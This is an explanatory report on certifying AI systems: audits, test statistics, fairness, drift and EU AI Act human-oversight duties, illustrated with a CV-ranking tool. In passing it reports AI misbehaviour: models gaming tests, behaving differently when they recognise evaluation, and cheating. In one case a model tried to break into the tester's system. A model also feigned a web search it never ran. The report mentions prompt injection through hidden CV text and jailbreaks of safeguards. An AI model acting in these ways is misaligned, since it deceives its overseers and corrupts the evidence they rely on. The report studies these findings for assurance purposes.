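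A system assessor could find the fault in an afternoon by taking 200 CVs and making a copy of each with the same total experience but a two-year break. If the criteria allow the scores of the original and the copy to differ by at most three points, the tool fails by a wide margin.

But certifying the system reveals the fault only because the criteria cover career breaks. If the certificate had rested on the company's own comparison of men and women, it would have missed the fault, as the management audit did. The supermarket's managers would need to see the criteria before relying on either certificate.

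### Processes or outcomes?

Certificates based on measured results rather than management can mislead too. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) criticise cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders verify specific claims about an AI system to which they have only limited access. With such a method, the company might prove, without handing over its tool, that the tool ranked 95% of a set of test applications correctly. Paris and colleagues argue that these methods depend on unexamined assumptions, which researchers make to turn a complicated governance problem into one a computer can handle. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people end up trusting a verification process they shouldn't. For example, the proof about the ranking tool could be mathematically valid even if all the test applications came from office workers and the supermarket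 was hiring shelf-stackers.

Their objection concerns technical verification, but it also applies to management audits. An auditor can establish in minutes that a bias review took place, who attended and who signed the record. Finding out whether those people asked the right questions takes far longer. If certification rewards whatever is easy to verify, companies will spend their money on tidy records. This can leave applicants worse off than if there were no certificate. When the woman with twelve years' experience complains, the company can produce a clean audit file, and she will find it harder to argue that the company was careless.

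The argument for certifying processes is that AI products keep changing. ISO/IEC 42001 notes that systems which continue to learn change their behaviour during use. Even if a ranking tool doesn't learn during use, a company that updates it every month will release 36 versions over the three-year life of a management-system certificate. A test of the first version gives direct evidence about that version only, whereas a good release procedure applies to all of them. A sound process also determines what happens after a failure. If a supermarket reports that the tool keeps ranking experienced applicants at the bottom, someone at the company that makes it has to be responsible for investigating. The draft of EN 18286 has separate chapters on monitoring after sale, serious incidents and changes to a system.

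This argument is strong only for processes that contain good tests. The company in the example would faithfully compare men and women 36 times and miss the fault every time. But once somebody has found the fault, a reliable procedure is the best way to stop it from coming back.

It therefore makes sense to examine both. Arai and Jankovic report that the Certification Working Group, a body of experts from universities, government, companies and non-profit organisations, recommends joint certificates that combine a management-system audit with an assessment of the product. ISO/IEC's rules already allow product certifiers to take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating work. For the ranking tool, the assessor would run the test with the altered CVs and require the company to add it to the release procedure. The annual audit would then check that staff had run the test on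 each of the past twelve versions and had blocked any that failed.

CEPA expects large companies to absorb the cost of following both the ISO and the European standard, while small suppliers may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors. Testing each product would add to the cost.

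## How far can testing show that an AI system is reliable, and for how long?

A buyer can often calculate how much evidence a product test provides, and that evidence tends to be weaker than a clean test report suggests. It also goes out of date when the product changes or people start using it differently.

### What assessors can measure

Accuracy is simple to measure when everyone agrees on the right answer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login technology, certifies fingerprint and face readers only if they accept the wrong person less than once in 10,000 attempts. For the applicant-ranking tool, an assessor first has to decide what counts as a right answer, such as a high score for people who later stay in the job for a year, or a ranking that matches the judgement of experienced recruiters. Neither has an agreed pass mark. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*,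 a brief from the European Commission's research service, says European standards may not be able to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says the standards should require providers to show that the measures and thresholds they chose are suitable.

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs vary in ways that should not matter. An assessor might save a CV in another file format, replace "shop assistant" with "sales assistant" or add a few typing errors, and see how much the score changes. Here too, the JRC brief expresses doubt that standards can prescribe one way of measuring robustness for every system.

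Some systems give a confidence level with each prediction. If the ranking tool gives 200 applicants an 80% chance of completing their probation, about 160 of them should do so. Statisticians call this calibration, which here refers to the tool's confidence, not people's trust in it. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a tool that gave every applicant the average chance would be calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Calibration is also hard to check in recruitment, because the supermarket finds out how applicants perform only if it hires them.

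Security tests measure how much effort an attack takes. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the tool scoring it to award full marks. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. There is no agreed number of hours after which a system counts as secure, and the time needed can fall quickly once somebody publishes a new attack.

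### Competing definitions of fairness

Differences between groups are easy to calculate, but people disagree about which differences matter. Suppose a job at a bakery counter needs previous experience. Of 100 local applicants, 50 have it, and of 100 recent immigrants, 20 do. In both groups, a ranking tool shortlists 80% of the applicants with experience and 10% of those without it.

| | Local applicants | Recent immigrants |
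|---|---|---|
| Suitable / unsuitable | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 |
| Suitable people on the shortlist | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable people on the shortlist | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the group on the shortlist | 45% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist who are suitable | 89% | 67% |

The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because a suitable person has the same chance of reaching the shortlist in either group. It is unfair if fairness means shortlisting an equal share of each group. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's suggests discrimination. Here the ratio is 24 to 45, or 53%. The tool is also unfair if shortlisted people from each group should be equally likely to be suitable, since a third of the shortlisted immigrants are unsuitable.

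Better engineering cannot remove the whole conflict. A tool that made no mistakes would equalise the error rates and the reliability of the shortlist, but it would still select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. To shortlist 45 immigrants, the supermarket would have to add 21 people, at least 17 of them without the experience. Whether it should depends partly on why so few immigrants have the experience and whether the job needs it. A certifier can report all three comparisons, but somebody else has to decide which one determines the result.

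### How many tests are enough?

The career-break test compares the ranking tool's scores for a CV with and without a career break. Even if the tool passes on every CV an assessor tries, it may still fail on others.

Let p be the tool's true failure rate, and assume that the tests are independent, so that one result gives no hint about the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

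(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If an assessor tests a system on 200 CVs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to a target of one failure in a billion runs, which would take about three billion failure-free runs.

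The bound for a small group is much looser. If immigrants supply 5% of the 3,000 CVs, they account for 150 tests, and the bound on their failure rate is 3/150, or 2%, which is twenty times the bound for all applicants. The assessor would need 3,000 CVs from immigrants to match the overall bound. If a narrower group, such as immigrants over 60, supplies only eight CVs and the system handles all eight correctly, the bound is about 31%.

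A tool can also pass a round of tests by luck. One that fails once in 1,000 cases will get through 3,000 tests without a failure about one time in twenty. If its maker keeps ordering new rounds of 3,000 tests, the tool has roughly an even chance of passing at least one of the first 14 rounds without a failure. A certifier therefore needs to know about every attempt, including those at other laboratories.

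Even good products will often fail a test that requires a perfect record. A tool that fails once in 2,000 cases fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. The alternative is to allow some failures and run more tests. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns software trained by trial and error in simulations, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests if none fails, 77 if one does and 306 if ten do.

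*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes building this arithmetic into regulation. An authority would publish in advance the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input variation a system must tolerate. A system would pass only if the upper bound on its failure rate was below the published limit. Under a 1% limit, the ranking tool's 200 clean tests would not be enough. One merit of the proposal is that somebody would have to state how much failure is tolerable. Statistics cannot determine that number, and a reasonable limit for missed tumours would be far too strict for misjudged CVs.

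### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test result should change somebody's mind. Suppose a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to give harmful answers in 1 in 1,000 cases or 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean tests, the size of a well-known set of harmful prompts, the chance that the system has the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result makes the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one. Ordinary testing can therefore provide convincing evidence about common faults but very little about rare ones. For harm rates below about 1 in 70,000, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean tests would not double the odds in favour of a system with half the rate.

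Targeted tests give stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure exposes 90% of bad systems and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, so the odds that a system is good rise ninefold if it survives a single attempt. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them for a fault that shows up once in 1,000 cases. The career-break test is also efficient, because a fault that affects nearly every CV with a break will show up within a few tries. However, a targeted test finds only the fault it looks for, and assessors seldom know how often it exposes bad systems or wrongly fails good ones.

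All these figures assume independent tests. An assessor who makes 30 small variations of each of 100 CVs has 3,000 tests, but may learn little more from them than from the original 100. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds similar problems in AI developers' published results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, and the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30. The 3/n formula can't be applied directly to such counts. A reported failure rate of 0% is even harder to use if the developer leaves out the number of tests or how it rounded the result, because four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

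### Why tests must resemble use

The upper bound applies only to the kind of case the assessor tested. The ranking tool might, for example, misread 0.1% of typed CVs and 4% of photographed ones. If 2% of the test CVs are photographs, the failure rate in the test would be about 0.18%. If 30% of the supermarket's applicants photograph their CVs, the rate in use would be about 1.3%, roughly seven times as high. Running more tests with the same mixture would give a more precise estimate of the test rate, but it would not reveal the higher rate in use.

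Assessors often start from whatever examples they have. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not match the pattern of real operating conditions, and that collecting enough labelled cases takes a long time. It recommends first modelling how often each condition occurs, then drawing or simulating cases in the same proportions. That would work for photographed CVs, because the supermarket can count them, but it is harder for conditions that nobody thought to record.

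Details of the test set-up can affect the results. *RT-Safe* (2026) describes AI models controlling agents in a simulated environment with moving obstacles. Collisions rose from 3.31 per episode when the simulation paused while the model worked out its next action to 6.38 when everything kept moving. The instructions for the real-time version also encouraged shorter actions, so timing may not account for the whole difference, but a safety certificate based on the paused version would still have misled buyers.

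### Mathematical guarantees

Researchers can sometimes prove, without testing every case, that a system will resist one kind of failure. Many image classifiers give a different answer when an image is changed too slightly for people to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and an attacker can often construct one easily. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the system's answer for a given input.

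A common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. The guaranteed distance is

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the winning answer appears, p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.32. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, an attacker could shift every value by nearly 0.006 without changing the answer. That is one or two steps on the usual scale of 256. Because p₁ and p₂ come from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Other methods give exact guarantees by tracing every possible change through the network,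 but they need a lot of computing power and restrict how engineers can design and train the model.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these guarantees do not amount to practical security and may even harm it. Their main point is that a guarantee means only that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. A classifier that labelled every scan "healthy" would be perfectly robust. An image an attacker has already altered can also receive a guarantee, which then protects the attacker's answer against correction. The usual guarantees do not cover rotated images or hidden triggers planted during training. Attackers who can see the guaranteed distances can use them to narrow their search for weak points. People who hear the word "guarantee" may also drop other precautions.

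This criticism applies most strongly to systems in use, where nobody yet knows the right answer. A certifier who tests a system on images with known labels can measure the share of answers that are both correct and guaranteed. That result is meaningful, but it covers only small numerical changes. It would help little with the ranking tool, because adding a career break to a CV changes whole lines of text, and the worry is how the tool treats those lines.

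### Open-ended systems

A ranking tool has one main task, so an assessor can at least try to describe its normal use. People use general-purpose models for tasks as different as homework and tax advice, and agents built on them can send emails, edit files or buy things. An assessor has no fixed list of these cases to sample from, and an agent's early mistakes change the situations it has to handle later.

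*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to sample from real use. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with the new model's behaviour after release. For harmful-content categories whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts.

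For the GPT-5.4 model, though, the method was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It also predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix. Sample size will remain a problem because, as they point out, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

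An outside certifier would also need access to conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private data, their predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with the private data. That is still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and many models can now tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test transcript as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's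 GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it often mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

The researchers in those experiments asked directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked might not think about it during one. But models sometimes bring up being tested unprompted. Williams and colleagues also looked at two groups of tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding for an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing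 aims its developers did not intend.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a certifier only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

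*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher who writes as peralice (2026), points towards the more familiar worry. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test, but in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the test measured agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. The researcher calls the result tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on a single test. It is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added sentence revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence.

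Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for the related Mythos 5.2 model, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need that information to adjust the test results.

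Models can also distort a test by cheating, since a score that rests on undetected cheating will overstate what the model can do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute caught all five advanced models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks. When a configuration error made one task impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system, and set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitoring software may miss some attempts.

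Testers often look for such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This method is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Li and colleagues also note that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

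Assessors can make tests look more like ordinary work. If the ranking tool runs on a general-purpose model, two CVs that differ only in a career break look suspicious when they arrive together, so an assessor could submit them weeks apart among hundreds of real applications. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes simulated coding sessions that began with the same requests as real ones. Its methods made the simulations more realistic, but a significant gap between them and real sessions remained. Assessors can also run the same test with and without obvious clues that it is a test and report both results, which would at least show how much the certificate depends on those clues.

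### Drift and updates

A system can become less reliable without anyone changing it, as the world around it changes. Engineers call this drift. Consider a tool trained on older job applications. Applicants' experience will change as supermarkets replace tills with self-checkouts, and when applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, employers can no longer infer much about them from polished wording. The tool may then give high scores to the wrong people.

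Updates change the system itself. The ranking tool's maker may rent a language model from a supplier that replaces or retires versions on its own timetable. A new version could be better on average but worse at reading foreign qualifications. In a survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating updates, and 70% relied on developers to test as a side task. The sample is small, but the results suggest many companies could not tell a certifier whether an update mattered.

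A test covers only the version tested, so a company that updates its tool every month and wants the assurance of 3,000 clean tests each time would need 36,000 tests a year. It can run fewer when an update leaves most of the system unchanged, but it needs good reasons to assume that the old results still apply, because small changes to a language model can have effects in unexpected places.

### When a change requires a new assessment

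Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in a regulated product and up to four for a biometric system. The body can renew either after a re-assessment. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The ranking tool's EU declaration, which the company issues itself, has no expiry date.

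Both kinds of system need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu does not qualify. Offering a tool for choosing shop-floor staff as a way to choose store managers probably does, because that changes its purpose. Replacing the system's language model is harder to classify, because the company has to test the system to find out whether the change affects compliance.

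If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. The ranking tool's maker decides this itself and has a commercial reason to treat most updates as minor, although the authorities can later disagree.

If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider decided in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The company could state, for example, that it will retrain its tool every three months on new hiring results and release a new version only if that version passes the career-break test. This rule is sensible if the plan is specific, but a vague plan might cover almost any change, and no outsider has to approve the plan for a self-assessed tool.

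The US Food and Drug Administration has a stricter version for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software and test each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

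A company that sells software for reading scans might plan to support new scanners. It could commit to testing the software on 500 scans from each one and releasing the update only if the software finds at least 90% of the tumours. Recommending treatments would be a new use, so the company would have to apply again before adding it. The regulator reviews the method for making changes before the results are known, so the company can't lower the pass mark after a disappointing one.

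### Yearly checks or checks at every update?

Certifiers usually audit on a fixed schedule, such as the yearly surveillance audits for management-system certificates. They could instead check a system whenever it changes. Suppose the ranking tool receives 12 updates a year, each with a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one serious fault that year is about 22%. A yearly check would find it, on average, about six months after it was introduced. If the tool scores 10,000 applicants a month, about 60,000 people would have received faulty scores by then. Testing each update before release, with a test that detects four in five serious faults, would reduce the chance of releasing one that year to about 5%.

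A tool's performance can drift between updates, so checking it only when it is updated can miss the problem. If the company left its tool alone for three years, nothing would trigger a check. The company may also not know that its supplier has changed the underlying model. Checks at regular intervals cover both cases, provided that the assessor tests the tool on recent applications and doesn't just confirm that the documents are in order.

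Automated tests and outside examinations work best together. The company can run its automated tests before every release at little extra cost, and an outside assessor can examine the tool once a year. That examination could come sooner if complaints rise suddenly or the mix of applicants changes. The assessor should use new cases each time. If the company runs the same 200 pairs of CVs before every release, its engineers will gradually fix the problems those pairs reveal, and the tool may handle those pairs well without handling other applicants any better than before.

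## What do human-oversight requirements ask for?

Even good tests will miss some faults, so the AI Act also requires that people can catch errors while a high-risk system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text including the 2026 amendments, sets out this requirement. It will apply to recruitment software from December 2027.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which here is the company behind the ranking tool. The company must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively during use, and must include a suitable interface. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the company has met the Act's other requirements. It therefore doesn't excuse the company from building a sound system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated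 decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

The company must also plan for misuse that it could reasonably foresee. For example, if the instructions require recruiters to read every CV but the screen shows ten names at a time, some will stop after the first ten.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the party using the system) to carry out, or do both. The ranking tool might hide each score until the recruiter has opened the CV, or its instructions might tell the supermarket to have a second recruiter read every application near the cut-off. The supermarket has to pay for that second recruiter, while writing the instruction costs the provider almost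 nothing.

### The five abilities

The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor it.** Recruiters should know, for example, that the tool reads photographed CVs poorly, and be able to notice if it suddenly ranks every school-leaver last.
- **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
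- **Interpret its output.** A score of 70 might mean a 70% chance of completing probation, or a better score than 70% of applicants.
- **Disregard, override or reverse its output**, or decide not to use it at all. Reversal matters when the output has already had an effect, such as a rejection email.
- **Intervene or stop it**, with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the tool stops after scoring 150 of 300 applications, the other 150 should not end up at the bottom of the list.

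An assessor can test a stop button by pressing it, but an overseer's awareness is much harder to inspect. Article 14 gives no figures for any of the five abilities, such as how many errors overseers must catch or how long they should have for each case.

### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification has an extra rule. If a stadium's cameras match a spectator to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need the necessary competence, training and authority.

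The word "separately" is important. Suppose each steward accepts one in five false matches. If they judge independently, both will accept only 4% of false matches. If the second steward sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. Double checking also rejects more correct matches. If each steward independently rejects 5% of them, the stadium will lose almost 10%.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though the rest of Article 14 still applies. The exception can be practical, since a border guard on a night shift may have no colleague to ask. But it can also remove the second check in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

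### What the deployer must do

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer, here the supermarket, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A trainee, however well trained, lacks the authority if they need a regional manager's permission to overrule the ranking. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, lists further duties: following the instructions for use, making sure the data entered are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending the tool if risks or malfunctions arise.

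Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The law firm DLA Piper notes that this assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight and handle complaints. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, so a supermarket hiring shop staff would not normally have to do the assessment.

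The assessment before sale covers none of these deployer duties, and it often takes place before the provider has found a customer. Even a certificate from a notified body therefore does not show that the supermarket has enough recruiters.

### Who can prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. Psychological research links it to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability, the social environment and system design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but little else on that list. The ranking tool's maker can warn recruiters not to trust the scores blindly, but it can't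 stop a supermarket from giving one recruiter four hours to review 600 applications, or 24 seconds each.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will think they can meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Awareness is also a narrow aim, since a lighter workload can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Warnings can also make people distrust a tool too much. A recruiter may then overrule good rankings, which harms the applicants who deserved their places.

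Enforcement is also difficult because a single decision seldom proves automation bias. A recruiter who approved a bad ranking may have thought about it and agreed. Proof would usually require many decisions and a correct answer to compare them with. Laux and Ruschemeier use a recruitment example to show how uncertain that answer can be. A provider states that its tool will meet the four-fifths rule for selection rates. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the promised 80%. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. They think a court would, for now, have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and look for signs such as implausibly quick approvals.

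Article 26 partly answers the criticism. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "competence, training and support" should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must deal with the causes of the bias that they control. This reading is sensible because support means little without enough time to do the work. However, a deployer such as a supermarket could reply that legislators named the bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

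If a provider correctly classifies its system as not high-risk because it only helps with a human assessment, neither article's oversight duties apply. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a gap, since people can rely too heavily on a system meant only to support them.

### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The wording suggests that a company can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision.

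The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on the score, even if someone at the lender can decide otherwise. The ranking tool could raise the same problem. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 300 applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 280. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that companies can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making decisions that count as automated under the GDPR.

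### Presence and oversight

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose testing whether a person is merely present by asking what would happen if that person did nothing. If the process would produce no decision, the person is "in the loop" and works like a gate. If the process would continue but the person could prevent or change its result, the person is "on the loop" and works like a switch. For example, a recruiter who must click "approve" before the tool sends any invitations is a gate. If the tool sends the invitations after an hour unless the recruiter objects, the recruiter is a switch.

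Neither position guarantees oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and able to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. A recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it is not overseeing the system, even though the process requires that approval. A colleague who watches the rankings closely and can halt them may protect applicants better, even if most decisions go through without her acting.

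Timing affects what an overseer can achieve. A manager who reviews the tool's rankings every Friday can correct it for later applicants, but the review comes too late for those who have already been turned down. A manager can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the tool to reject anyone automatically, and revise them as problems emerge.

Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight, by definition, takes place outside the decision. That does not fit the Act very well, because Article 14 warns of automation bias particularly in systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, and so appears to treat the recruiter who makes the choice as an overseer. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can both decide and oversee. They recommend treating that overlap as a design problem, because a recruiter who relies on the tool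 all day may lose the distance needed to judge it. The supermarket could have somebody else review the overall pattern of decisions, or the tool could flag cases where the recruiter's choices differ from an independent benchmark.

### Standards and guidelines

The planned European standard on human oversight has changed its number, which makes older guidance confusing. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), draft standard 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight in February 2026. By July the drafters had split it into three. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 18229-1 as covering only logging and 18229-3 as covering human oversight.

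Part 3 is a draft and does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The quality-management standard EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments and too few votes in a consultation that closed in January 2026, and it became a harmonised standard nine months later, in October. If Part 3 also takes nine months after its consultation, it will be ready around July 2027, five months before the rules for recruitment apply.

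DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) splits the requirements of Article 14 across separate clauses, according to its contents list. Some cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving to a safe state. Others cover how quickly people must react, what to do if nobody can intervene in time, and how to avoid overloading overseers. For biometric systems, the draft covers technical barriers against using unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent.

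The draft also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, so it evidently goes beyond a warning. This partly meets Laux and Ruschemeier's concerns, although they wanted standards to refer to the latest research on all the relevant biases. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page inviting comments on the draft, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A supermarket that buys a finished tool is therefore not the main audience, although the draft does cover the measures that providers leave to deployers.

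ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is an international draft for a wider audience, covering all types of organisation. A ballot on it ran until February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. The final version will still offer guidance, not requirements that a system can pass or fail.

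Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has already published its guideline (AESIA, 2025). The current version is dated 10 December 2025, and AESIA planned to revise it after the EU amended the Act. The guideline is not legally binding. Its most concrete suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real error.

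The guideline ends with a list of 32 documents that could serve as evidence. Twenty-four of them concern how the system and its interface support the Act's other requirements, such as data and cybersecurity. The list includes a manual describing the forced-error mode but no record of how staff performed in it. A company could therefore assemble all 32 documents without showing that anyone had ever caught a mistake.

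AESIA also recommends that a person approve each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. An approval step does prevent the system from acting before anyone has looked. But Baum and Laux's objection is especially strong when there are many actions to approve. The recruiter with 24 seconds for each application would satisfy AESIA's recommendation while hardly overseeing the tool.

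The EDPS checklist addresses overseers' working conditions more directly. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, records of every override, regular tests of how staff decide without the system, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS presents it as an aid to reflection and improvement, not a formal compliance test.

### Four requirements for the ranking tool

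An assessor could combine these ideas into requirements for the ranking tool. The numbers below are invented.

| Requirement | Responsible party | Acceptable evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters can tell what raised or lowered a score | Tool's maker | Recruiters correctly explain 20 sample scores, and the scores change as expected when the assessor edits the CVs | A general description of the model |
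| Recruiters can overrule the ranking or stop the tool without losing any applications | Tool's maker | A demonstration with 300 test applications, and a log of the tool's rankings and the recruiters' decisions | A screenshot of the stop button |
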